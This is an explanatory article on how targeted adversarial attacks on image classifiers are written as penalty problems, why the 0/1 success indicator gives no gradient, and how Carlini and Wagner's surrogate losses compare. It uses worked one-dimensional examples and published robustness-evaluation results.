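# Penalty formulations of targeted adversarial attacks and the non-differentiable success indicator

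## The constrained problem behind a targeted attack

A targeted adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier assign that input to a class the attacker has chosen. Usually the input is a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, and the attacker shifts its pixel values so slightly that it looks the same to a person but gets the chosen label. This is a constrained optimisation problem in which the attacker makes the change as small as possible, on condition that the classifier outputs the chosen class and the result is still a valid image. Gradient descent, the standard method for optimising neural networks, minimises a single function and has no built-in way to enforce such conditions. Attackers therefore usually rewrite the problem as a penalty formulation, a single objective that adds the size of the change to a weighted measure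 of how far the classifier is from the chosen class. Much of the difficulty is in choosing that measure, because whether the attack has succeeded is a yes-or-no question, and the answer has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

### Classifiers, gradients and distances

A classifier maps an input x, a list of n numbers, to one of m classes. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and Zᵢ(x) denotes the logit of class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability (the "argmax"). Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

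An attacker keeps the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, using the gradient of some score with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of n numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel's value rose. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass. This requires full access to the model, known as the white-box setting. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe gradient descent on the input as the most widely adopted way of generating adversarial examples.

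The attack adds a perturbation δ to x, giving the attacked input x' = x + δ. Researchers mostly measure the size of δ in one of three ways. The L0 distance counts the coordinates that differ, the L2 distance is Euclidean length, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. These measures can give very different results. Adding 0.1 to each of 100 pixels and adding 1 to a single pixel both give an L2 distance of 1, but the first change has an L0 distance of 100 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1, while the second has a distance of 1 under both measures. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack is the best-known penalty formulation, used all three distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and conceded that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

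### The original formulation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem in the form that later work inherited. With t for the target class, it reads:

- minimise the L2 size of δ
- subject to C(x + δ) = t
- and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last line is the box constraint, which keeps pixel values within the range an image file can hold. Many later papers minimise the squared distance instead, which has the same solution because squaring preserves the order of lengths.

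Szegedy and colleagues noted that the closest image of class t may not be unique and that the task is trivial if the classifier already assigns x to t. Computing the exact answer is, in general, "a hard problem", so they approximated it with a penalty version and an optimiser called L-BFGS.

The approximation found an adversarial example very close to the original for every network and every sample studied. It made AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, classify assorted photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065. Experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also show why the search has to be an optimisation. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Successful perturbations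 exist very near the input, but an attacker who samples at random will rarely find one.

### Which class, and how large a change

An untargeted attack has no chosen target t and requires only that C(x') differ from the correct label. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest targeted perturbation over all wrong classes. The size of the perturbation needed depends a good deal on the target. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner reported an average L2 distance of 1.36 with the easiest target class for each image and 2.60 with the hardest.

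Tramèr and colleagues note that attack papers mostly run targeted attacks and defence papers mostly run untargeted ones. Papers tend to report the case that makes their own result stronger, because a targeted attack is harder to carry out and robustness to untargeted attacks is harder to achieve. Targeted attacks can also be more meaningful on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an untargeted attack might only confuse a German shepherd with a Doberman, which may not mean much.

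The theoretical ordering does not always hold in practice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks, because many untargeted attacks lower the confidence in the correct class while targeted attacks raise the confidence in another, which sometimes works better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) target, in turn, each of the nine wrong classes to which the model assigns the highest confidence, and accept any resulting misclassification.

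Szegedy and colleagues pose a minimum-norm problem, in which the attacker requires success and minimises the distance from the original input. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker instead sets a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and looks for the one within that limit that raises the classification loss the most. Projected gradient descent, the standard method for fixed-budget attacks, takes a gradient step and then moves the result back inside the allowed ball whenever it has left it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats both families as answers to one problem with two competing objectives, a small perturbation and a confident misclassification.

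Minimum-norm attacks give more information per run than fixed-budget attacks. An evaluator can sort the smallest distances found for each test image to get the model's accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget attack gives the accuracy at only one budget, so the evaluator has to repeat it or search over ε to get the rest. Model rankings can depend on the budget: when Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget for 20 defended models on CIFAR-10, 17 of them moved at least five places.

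The two families overlap, though. APGD was designed for fixed budgets, but when combined with a search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, variants of it led the L-infinity rankings of Cinà and colleagues on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Why defenders run attacks on their own models

Security is the obvious reason to search for adversarial inputs, but the search is also useful when no attacker is expected. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues estimate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

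Such a search gives an upper bound on d*, the true smallest distance at which some valid input gets the label t. If an attack produces a successful x' at distance d, then d* is at most d. If the attack fails, or succeeds only at a great distance, d* may still be small, because the search may have missed a closer example. A weak attack can therefore only overstate the model's robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example lies within a given radius, which is much harder to produce.

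Defenders have made this mistake repeatedly. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probability outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with their own method and succeeded every time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless to an attacker. The team broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all the original evaluations had included attacks tailored to the defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a later case and likewise attributes the problem mainly to evaluation method.

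*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how loose the bound is for a good attack, using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The study started from examples found by the Carlini-Wagner attack and used the verification program described in *Reluplex* (2017) to close in on the true minimum by binary search. Under the L-infinity distance, the attack's examples lay at 0.042 on average and the true minimum at 0.038, an average gap of about 12%. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

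The average may make the attack look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only the 38 of 90 cases in which the verifier finished. In those cases, the adversarial examples were closer to the original than in the full set, where the attack's average distance was 0.063.

For larger networks, evaluators usually don't know the true minimum, so they compare each attack with the best result from a pool of attacks. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations this way, and none matched the pool's best result in every case. In some cases, the implementation mattered as much as the attack's mathematics. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), APGD scored 90.9% of the best achievable result in its authors' code and about 26% in another library.

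### The easy parts and the hard part

The distance is the easiest part of the problem, at least for L2. The gradient of the squared distance is 2δ, so a descent step on this term alone shrinks every coordinate of the perturbation in proportion to its size. The unsquared distance has no gradient at δ = 0, where an attack would naturally start. L0 and L-infinity are less convenient. L0 jumps when a coordinate becomes zero or stops being zero, and is constant otherwise. L-infinity depends only on the largest coordinate, and Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent on it swung back and forth between two coordinates of nearly equal size.

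The box constraint is easy to enforce because it bounds each coordinate independently. Clamping, which replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, therefore gives the nearest valid point. Attack code does this routinely, as in the single-step attacks of *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

The class requirement C(x + δ) = t has neither of these conveniences. Projecting x onto the region of class t means finding the nearest input with that label, which is the original problem without the box constraint. The projection would be manageable for a linear classifier, because each condition "the logit of t is at least the logit of i" defines a half-space, and the region of class t is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex.

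Deep networks replace the flat class boundaries of a linear classifier with bent ones. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Each pattern of units switched on or off has its own linear formula, and k units allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. The region of class t can combine pieces from many of these patterns, so it need not be convex. *Reluplex* includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

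Differentiating the constraint does not help either, because C(x + δ) is a label that either equals t or does not. However, the classifier computes this label from logits, which change continuously with the input. The target deficit is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. The classifier outputs t when the deficit is below zero and another class when it is above zero.

### A one-dimensional example

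A classifier with a single input number shows how these parts interact. Let x = 0.2, let the box be [0, 1], and measure the change δ by δ². Suppose the target deficit is 2.5 − 5δ, so that the target class is 2.5 logits behind at the original input and each increase of 0.1 in the input closes the gap by 0.5.

| δ | x' = 0.2 + δ | Squared distance δ² | Target deficit | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
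| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.5 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.0 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0 | yes (tie) |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.5 | yes |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 | −1.5 | yes |

The smallest successful change is δ = 0.5, at a squared distance of 0.25. The logits are equal there, and a tie counts as a success in this example, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's formulation. If success required a strict inequality, the attacker could get arbitrarily close to 0.5, but there would be no smallest successful change.

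The box allows any δ from −0.2 to 0.8, so it does not affect the answer here. If valid inputs stopped at 0.6, the same classifier would assign none of them to class t, and the constrained problem would have no solution.

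## The success indicator and why it gives no gradient

The last column of the table above shows whether the attack succeeds for each δ. The success indicator, 1[C(x + δ) = t], is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Gradient descent minimises, so an attack objective uses the failure indicator, 1[attack fails], which is 0 when the classifier outputs class t and 1 otherwise. The two indicators add up to 1, so their derivatives differ only in sign.

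### Flat everywhere except at a jump

Suppose the logit of class t is 1 below the largest logit at some input. Logits change continuously, so class t is also behind at every input close enough to this one, and 1[attack fails] equals 1 at all of them. A derivative is the limit of the change in a function divided by the size of the step. Here the change is 0 for every small enough step, so all n entries of the gradient are 0. The same argument applies at inputs where class t is ahead.

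The indicator jumps at the boundary between the two regions. In the one-dimensional example, the boundary is at δ = 0.5, where a tie counts as a success. A step back by h raises 1[attack fails] from 0 to 1, so the ratio is −1/h, whose magnitude grows without limit as h shrinks. A step forward by h gives a ratio of 0. The two limits disagree, so no derivative exists at this point. An optimiser will hardly ever land exactly on the boundary, because it is normally a surface with no volume.

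Grosse makes the same argument about a network's weights in *Training a Classifier*. A small enough change to one weight leaves the predictions, and therefore the number of errors, unchanged, so "Gradient descent will go nowhere." Fixed-budget attacks have the same problem. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) start from an attacker who maximises the classification error within a budget, and note that first-order methods, which use only gradients, cannot handle the discontinuity of that error.

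The target deficit, 2.5 − 5δ in the example, has a useful slope of −5. But 1[attack fails] is a step function of the deficit, so the chain rule multiplies −5 by the slope of the step, which is 0.

Estimating the slope numerically does not help much either. From δ = 0, trial steps of 0.1 and 0.4 leave the indicator at 1. A step of 0.5 changes it, but an attacker who already knew the direction and size of that step would not need the estimate. Attacks that see only the output label, such as *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), can extract a direction from yes-or-no answers by sampling many random points.

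### A correct objective that descent cannot use

The indicator can still express the attacker's goal exactly. In the example, the objective is

F(δ) = δ² + c · 1[attack fails],

where c is the penalty weight. Among failed attacks, the lowest value is c, at δ = 0. Among successful ones, it is 0.25, at δ = 0.5. So if c is above 0.25, the minimiser is δ = 0.5, the solution of the constrained problem. If c is below 0.25, leaving the input alone is cheaper.

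With c = 1, the values and slopes are:

| δ | F(δ) | Slope of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | undefined |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

The slope is 2δ on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent starts at δ = 0 and never moves. If it starts at δ = 0.3, it goes back to 0. A larger c makes no difference, because c does not appear in the slope.

Starting from a successful attack doesn't fix this. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies δ by 0.8, so a run from δ = 0.8 goes to 0.64, 0.512 and then 0.41. The third step crosses the boundary and raises F from 0.26 to 1.17. The gradient at 0.512 doesn't reflect this increase, and the run continues towards 0.

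The same holds with n pixels. Any c above the smallest squared distance from the original input to a valid input labelled t puts the minimum at the closest such input. That squared distance cannot exceed n when every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so c = n + 1 is enough, provided a solution exists. The indicator is therefore an exact penalty, meaning that some finite weight gives the solution of the constrained problem. If no valid input gets the label t, the indicator is 1 everywhere and the minimiser is the original input.

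### The other "indicator function"

In convex analysis, the "indicator function" of an allowed set is 0 inside the set and infinite outside it, whereas the 0/1 indicator is 1 inside and 0 outside. If the allowed set is the successful attacks, the convex-analysis version is the limit of c · 1[attack fails] as c grows without bound. It needs no weight because no reduction in distance can offset an infinite penalty.

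Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, use this function to move constraints into the objective. The new problem is equivalent to the old one, but its objective is generally not differentiable, which rules out Newton's method, as the textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* points out. The chapter instead uses a logarithmic barrier, a smooth function that rises to infinity as a point approaches the edge of the allowed set from inside.

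In the one-dimensional example, the barrier version minimises δ² − (1/τ) log(5δ − 2.5), where a larger τ gives a closer approximation. The minimum approaches 0.5 as τ grows, from about 0.585 at τ = 10 to 0.510 at τ = 100. However, the logarithm is defined only for δ above 0.5, so the method needs a starting point that already satisfies the constraint. An attack normally starts from the original image, which does not satisfy it. An attacker could start from another image of class t, but that image may be far from x.

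For simple sets, an optimiser can use the infinite indicator without a gradient. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, describe methods built on the proximal operator, which takes a point v and returns the x that minimises f(x) + ½‖x − v‖². If f is the infinite indicator of a closed convex set, the operator returns the point of the set nearest to v, which for the box constraint means clamping each coordinate of v to its allowed range.

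Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a targeted attack with an indicator that is 0 when the target deficit is at most 0 and infinite otherwise. Their method keeps two copies of the attacked image, one for the distance and one for the class requirement, and updates them in turn while pulling them together. With the indicator, updating the second copy would require projecting it onto the region of class t, which is about as hard as the original problem. Zhao and colleagues instead used a differentiable loss from Carlini and Wagner and minimised it by gradient descent.

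### As an added term and as a factor

The 0/1 indicator can enter an objective in two ways. In F it is an added term, and away from the boundary it contributes nothing to the gradient. It can also multiply a loss J that does have a slope. The product rule then gives

∇(1[attack fails] · J) = 1[attack fails] · ∇J + J · ∇1[attack fails].

Away from the boundary, the last term is 0. This leaves ∇J while the attack fails and 0 once it succeeds, so the indicator turns the gradient of J on or off.

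An added indicator can still be useful for its value. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes an untargeted attack that changes as few input values as possible. Its loss is the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit, or 0 if it doesn't, plus an indicator that adds 1 while the classifier is still correct. The objective is this loss plus a smooth approximation of the fraction of values changed, which is always below 1. The objective is therefore below 1 for every successful input and at least 1 for every failed one, as in the worked example with a large enough c. The attack gets its direction from the other two terms, because Cinà and colleagues set the indicator's gradient to zero everywhere, which they report did not affect the results.

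Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, multiplies a classification loss by the indicator. Tsai trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into whole images, to draw digits that people read as one class and a classifier assigns to another. The attack loss is the average of 1[attack fails] · J over the generated images, where J is a classification loss for the target class t, such as cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability of class t). Images that already fool the classifier contribute nothing to the attack loss.

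### Two meanings of "dropping" the indicator

A description of an attack may say that it "drops" the non-differentiable indicator. This can mean deleting the indicator from the formula, or keeping it and treating it as a constant during differentiation. For an added term the choice makes no difference to the gradient. For a factor it does, as the one-dimensional example shows with c = 1 and the target deficit as J:

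| Objective | Slope while failing | Slope after success | Descent from δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ² + 1[attack fails] | 2δ | 2δ | stays at 0 |
| δ² + 1[attack fails] · (2.5 − 5δ) | 2δ − 5 | 2δ | hovers around 0.5 |
| δ² + (2.5 − 5δ) | 2δ − 5 | 2δ − 5 | stops at 0.8, the edge of the box |

The third objective is the second without its indicator, so it still rewards a lower deficit after the attack has succeeded. Without the box, descent would continue to δ = 2.5. The box stops it at a squared distance of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the best attack. A smaller weight reduces the overshoot, but only c = 0.2 puts the minimum exactly at δ = 0.5. If the indicator is kept as a factor, any c above 0.2 brings the attack to the boundary. Tsai also tried the version without the indicator, and the generated digits drifted towards the shape of the target class.

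If we treat the indicator as a constant when differentiating, it still switches the loss on and off. With a step size of 0.02, the second objective takes δ from 0 to 0.543 in six steps. The loss then switches off, and the distance term pulls δ back to 0.521, 0.501 and 0.481. At 0.481 the attack fails again, so the loss switches back on and the next step takes δ to 0.561. δ never settles, but it passes very close to the answer.

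Software usually applies this treatment too. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, supports gradients only for floating-point and complex numbers (*Automatic differentiation package*), and a comparison such as "is the predicted class t?" returns true or false. A reply in the forum thread *How to ensure BP in custom loss function* confirms that an equality test cuts its output off from the gradient computation. If a programmer multiplies J by such a test, the result has the gradient of J when the test is true and a gradient of zero when it is false. JAX, another such library, provides an explicit function for this, stop_gradient, which returns its input unchanged but makes differentiation treat the result as a constant.

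Treating the indicator as a constant leaves the effect of its jump out of the gradient. In the second objective, the product has no jump because the deficit is already 0 at the boundary, so the product is a hinge, which has the switch built in. Cross-entropy, however, is still positive at the boundary. When two classes tie at a probability of one half each, it equals log 2, or about 0.69, so the product drops from 0.69 to 0 as the attack succeeds, and the gradient does not include this drop.

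For a single image, the computed gradient is the true gradient wherever one exists. It is not the true gradient of an average over random inputs, because averaging turns the jump into a slope. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives the example of maximising the average of −½θ² + 1[s + θ ≥ 0] over s, where s has a standard normal distribution. Differentiating at each s and then averaging gives −θ, which puts the maximum at θ = 0. But the average of the indicator is the probability that s is at least −θ, which rises with θ at a rate given by the normal density. The true slope at θ = 0 is therefore about 0.40, and the true maximum is near θ = 0.37.

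*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) splits the gradient of such averages into the ordinary part and a boundary term, which comes from the surface where the function jumps and is harder to estimate. Tsai's objective is an average over random noise, so with cross-entropy as J its exact gradient also has a boundary term. Treating the indicator as a constant omits that term and so understates the benefit of moving borderline images into the target class. The software raises no error, although according to PyTorch's documentation, automatic differentiation is valid only if every elementary function used is differentiable.

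### Uses that need no derivative

An attack can run the success test at every step at almost no extra cost, since it computes the logits anyway. It can use the answer in at least five ways:

- The test can mask a loss, as in Tsai's objective. Tsai also suggests a softer mask, which multiplies the losses of successful images by a number below 1 instead of removing them.
- A stopping rule ends the run at the first success. This saves computation but may give up a closer example. In the run described above it would return δ = 0.543, although 0.501 was two steps away.
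- The answer can steer other settings. σ-zero resets small changes to zero at each step, and it raises the threshold for "small" after a success and lowers it after a failure. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, periodically increase a penalty parameter if the attack has not yet succeeded and its constraint has stopped improving.
- An acceptance test rejects any step that would lose success. In the descent from δ = 0.8, it would refuse the move from 0.512 to 0.41. Halving the step size four times gives 0.506, which it would accept.
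- A record keeps the closest successful input so far, and the attack returns that input at the end. The descent from 0.8 would then return 0.512 even though it ended near 0.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that many attacks return the last point of the run even when it is not adversarial, and so discard valid adversarial examples from earlier steps. Counting these runs as failures overstates the model's robustness. The paper proposes wrapping the attack in a function that tracks and returns the best result, which leaves the objective and its gradient unchanged.

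## Differentiable replacements for the target-class requirement

The success test can stop, steer or filter an attack, but it cannot give a direction of descent. For that the attacker needs a surrogate loss, a function with useful gradients that stands in for the test. Carlini and Wagner set out what such a function f must satisfy:

f(x') ≤ 0 if and only if C(x') = t.

The constraint C(x') = t can be replaced by f(x') ≤ 0 if f is at or below zero exactly when the classifier assigns x' to t. The penalty objective then becomes distance + c · f(x'). Without this equivalence, the optimiser might stop at a failed attack where f is at or below zero, or the constraint might exclude the closest successful attack because f is above zero there.

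### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner list seven candidates. In the table below, pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i, v is the highest probability of any class other than t, minus pₜ, and the target deficit u is the same difference between logits. Cross-entropy towards t is −log pₜ. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth approximation of max(z, 0).

| | Formula as printed | At or below zero when | Meets the requirement? |
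|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −(−log pₜ) + 1 | pₜ ≤ 0.37 | no, the sign is wrong |
| f₂ | max(v, 0) | v ≤ 0 | yes |
| f₃ | softplus(v) − log 2 | v ≤ 0 | yes |
| f₄ | max(0.5 − pₜ, 0) | pₜ ≥ 0.5 | sufficient, not necessary |
| f₅ | −log(2pₜ − 2) | never defined | no |
| f₆ | max(u, 0) | u ≤ 0 | yes |
| f₇ | softplus(u) − log 2 | u ≤ 0 | yes |

Four of the seven functions meet the requirement if a tie counts as a success. Softplus equals log 2 at zero, so f₃ and f₇ subtract log 2, which doesn't affect the gradient.

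As printed, f₁ falls as pₜ falls, so minimizing it would push the input away from the target class. Flipping the sign gives −log pₜ − 1, which still fails the requirement because it is negative when the target has probability 0.4 and a rival has 0.6, even though the classifier chooses the rival. Replacing 1 with log 2 makes the function reach zero at pₜ = 0.5.

The formula for f₅ is undefined because it takes the logarithm of 2pₜ − 2, which is never positive when pₜ is a probability. The intended formula is probably −log(2pₜ), which is also zero at pₜ = 0.5. This equals −log pₜ − log 2, so the natural corrections of f₁ and f₅ give the same function.

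That function and f₄ share a weakness when there are more than two classes. If t has probability 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each, t is the predicted class, but f₄ is still 0.1. An attack that requires f₄ ≤ 0 therefore has to move the input past the class boundary until t has probability of at least 0.5. Two-class problems are unaffected because the predicted class always has at least that probability.

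### The hinge as a switch

The function f₆ is a hinge on the target deficit. Let j be the class with the highest logit other than t, so that u = Zⱼ − Zₜ. Wherever j is unique, the gradient of the deficit is

∇u = ∇Zⱼ − ∇Zₜ.

A descent step along it lowers the leading rival and raises the target. While the attack fails, u is positive and max(u, 0) equals u, so the hinge has the gradient ∇u. Once t is strictly ahead, u is negative and the hinge equals 0 at every nearby input, so its gradient is 0. Away from ties,

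∇max(u, 0) = 1[attack fails] · ∇u.

The hinge therefore switches off when the attack succeeds, so the programmer does not have to multiply by an indicator. With the squared distance, the gradient of the whole objective is 2δ + c∇u before success and 2δ afterwards, so the run in the one-dimensional example hovered around the boundary.

The hinge has a kink where the target class exactly ties with the highest-scoring other class. The gradient is ∇u on one side and 0 on the other, and software uses one of the permitted values at the tie itself. There is another kink where the largest non-target logit changes from one class to another, and the gradient switches from the first class's logit to the second's.

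Softplus replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Its gradient is ∇u multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), a factor that is close to 1 when t is far behind, one half at a tie and close to 0 when t is far ahead. Since the factor never reaches zero, the loss keeps pushing t further ahead after the attack succeeds. In the one-dimensional example, where u = 2.5 − 5δ, the hinge with c = 1 has its minimum at the correct answer, δ = 0.5. Softplus with c = 1 has its minimum at about 0.69, and moving it to 0.5 requires c = 0.4.

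The attack that Carlini and Wagner finally adopted uses the hinge, with an adjustable floor for attackers who need a confident misclassification.

### The comparison on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested all seven functions on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each function, they used 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser per round. The table gives the success rate and mean L2 distance for the easiest, a random and the hardest target class, under one of the three methods they tried for keeping pixels in range.

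| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 100%, 2.46 | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 7.76 |
| f₂ | 80%, 4.55 | 44%, 3.22 | 18%, 2.93 |
| f₃ | 77%, 4.54 | 44%, 3.47 | 17%, 3.09 |
| f₄ | 86%, 5.01 | 55%, 4.03 | 24%, 3.55 |
| f₅ | 100%, 1.97 | 100%, 3.58 | 100%, 6.42 |
| f₆ | 100%, 1.94 | 100%, 3.47 | 100%, 6.03 |
| f₇ | 100%, 1.96 | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 6.20 |

The mean distances cover only successful attacks, so a low mean is misleading when the success rate is also low. Against the hardest target, f₂ has a mean of 2.93 and f₆ a mean of 6.03, but f₂ succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easier ones. Among the functions that always succeeded, f₆ gave the shortest distances, and those of f₇ and f₅ were only slightly longer.

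The functions f₂ and f₆ differ only in that f₂ applies the formula to probabilities and f₆ applies it to logits. Using logits raised the success rate against the hardest target from 18% to 100%.

In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy (f₁) succeeded every time, at distances 25% to 29% longer than those of f₆, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ succeeded far less often. Their text does not quite match these figures, because it describes cross-entropy as the worst-performing objective. They add that earlier work had recommended it most often.

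The gap between the results for f₁ and f₅ is also hard to explain. If both were the repaired versions, their gradients would be identical and their distances should have been nearly so, but the mean distances for the easiest target were 2.46 and 1.97. Either Carlini and Wagner ran something other than the natural repair of one formula, or numerical details caused the difference. There is strong evidence against differences of probabilities, but much weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

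### Vanishing gradients along the path

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to how probabilities change between the original image and the adversarial one. They interpolated linearly between the two for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The logit of t changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns a linear change in logits into an S-shaped change in probability, which is nearly flat at the start and steep near the class boundary.

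If f is nearly flat at the original image, c must be large. The attack leaves that image only if a small step lowers c · f by more than it raises the distance, so c has to exceed 1/|∇f|. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there, which requires a c of about a million, and their search found an average c of 10⁶ for f₄. Near the closest adversarial example, the gradient is about 2⁻¹, so with the same c the loss term outweighs the distance term by a factor of about 500,000. The distance then has almost no effect on the optimiser's steps, so no fixed c works well at both the start and the end of the path.

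This account fits f₄ well, but Carlini and Wagner also apply it to f₁, on the grounds that its gradient is the same as that of pₜ. That is not true of cross-entropy, because the logarithm largely undoes the exponential in softmax. With two classes, the slope of each loss with respect to the target deficit is:

| Loss | t is 14 logits behind | t is just behind | t is 5 logits ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
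| f₄ | 0.0000008 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −log pₜ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| f₆ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a deficit of 14 logits, f₄ has a slope of roughly 2⁻²⁰, in line with the reported figure. Cross-entropy towards t has nearly its full slope there, and in the two-class case it equals the softplus of the deficit. In theory, then, f₁ should behave much like f₇ once repaired. The results fit this prediction for f₅ but not for f₁.

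With more classes, the gradient of cross-entropy towards t is

∇(−log pₜ) = Σᵢ≠ₜ pᵢ ∇(Zᵢ − Zₜ).

The gradient of −log pₜ is a sum over the rival classes, in which the gradient of each rival's logit minus the logit of t is weighted by that rival's probability. If one rival has nearly all the probability, as the correct class usually does at the original image, the sum is almost exactly ∇u, where u is the largest rival logit minus the logit of t. The value of −log pₜ is also close to max(u, 0). It is never lower and exceeds it by at most log m, where m is the number of classes, or 2.3 for ten classes.

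*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) found that cross-entropy and the logit margin performed about equally well in untargeted attacks on most models, with the margin slightly better on some. Other untargeted comparisons show a clearer advantage for the margin, and there is a theoretical reason to expect one.

### Maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

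An untargeted attack usually maximises −log pᵧ, the cross-entropy for the correct class y, within a fixed budget. Robey and colleagues argue that this objective can fail even if the optimiser finds its maximum. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss taken from training, where the learner minimises it as an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising the bound limits the error, but an attacker who maximises it has no guarantee of causing a misclassification, since the error can be zero even when the bound is high.

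Their example compares two probability vectors over K classes, with the first class correct and a small number ε:

- A = (1/K + ε, 1/K − ε, 1/K, …, 1/K)
- B = (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0, …, 0)

The classifier is right at A and wrong at B. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, the correct class has a probability of 0.11 at A and 0.49 at B, so the cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy and can reach either point would choose A and report that the attack had failed. Spreading probability over many classes can raise the cross-entropy, but an error requires only that one other class become more probable than the correct one. This conflict cannot arise with two classes, because pᵧ alone determines which class is more probable.

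The attacker can instead maximise the margin Zⱼ − Zᵧ over both the perturbation and the wrong class j. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error; if it is negative, the budget contains no adversarial example. Robey and colleagues stress that this is an exact reformulation of the error-maximisation problem, not a relaxation. The attacker solves K − 1 differentiable problems, one for each wrong class, and keeps the result with the largest margin.

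The guarantee depends on finding the global maximum, which gradient ascent on a deep network may not do. In practice, the method still came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine defended CIFAR-10 models, using 30 steps per class with a standard optimiser. AutoAttack is a widely used ensemble of four attacks, and it ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. A targeted version of APGD with 30 iterations was at least as strong on all nine models, so much of the benefit may come from attacking one class at a time.

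Gowal and colleagues had earlier shown why it helps to target each wrong class separately. In their one-dimensional example, a linear classifier has three classes, and only one wrong class can outscore the correct one, at the left end of the allowed range. The other wrong class's score approaches the correct one's towards the right end but never exceeds it. Gradient ascent on the margin of the highest-scoring wrong class moves to the right end if it starts in the right half, and stops at an input that the classifier still labels correctly. Two random starts find the error 75% of the time, while one run per wrong class always finds it. In a million random linear classifiers of this kind, two random starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where an error was possible.

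### Cross-entropy towards a chosen class

For a targeted attack the inequality works in the attacker's favour. If the attack fails, some other class has at least the probability of t, so pₜ is at most one half and −log pₜ is at least log 2. If the attack succeeds, −log pₜ is still at least zero. Therefore

1[attack fails] ≤ −log pₜ / log 2.

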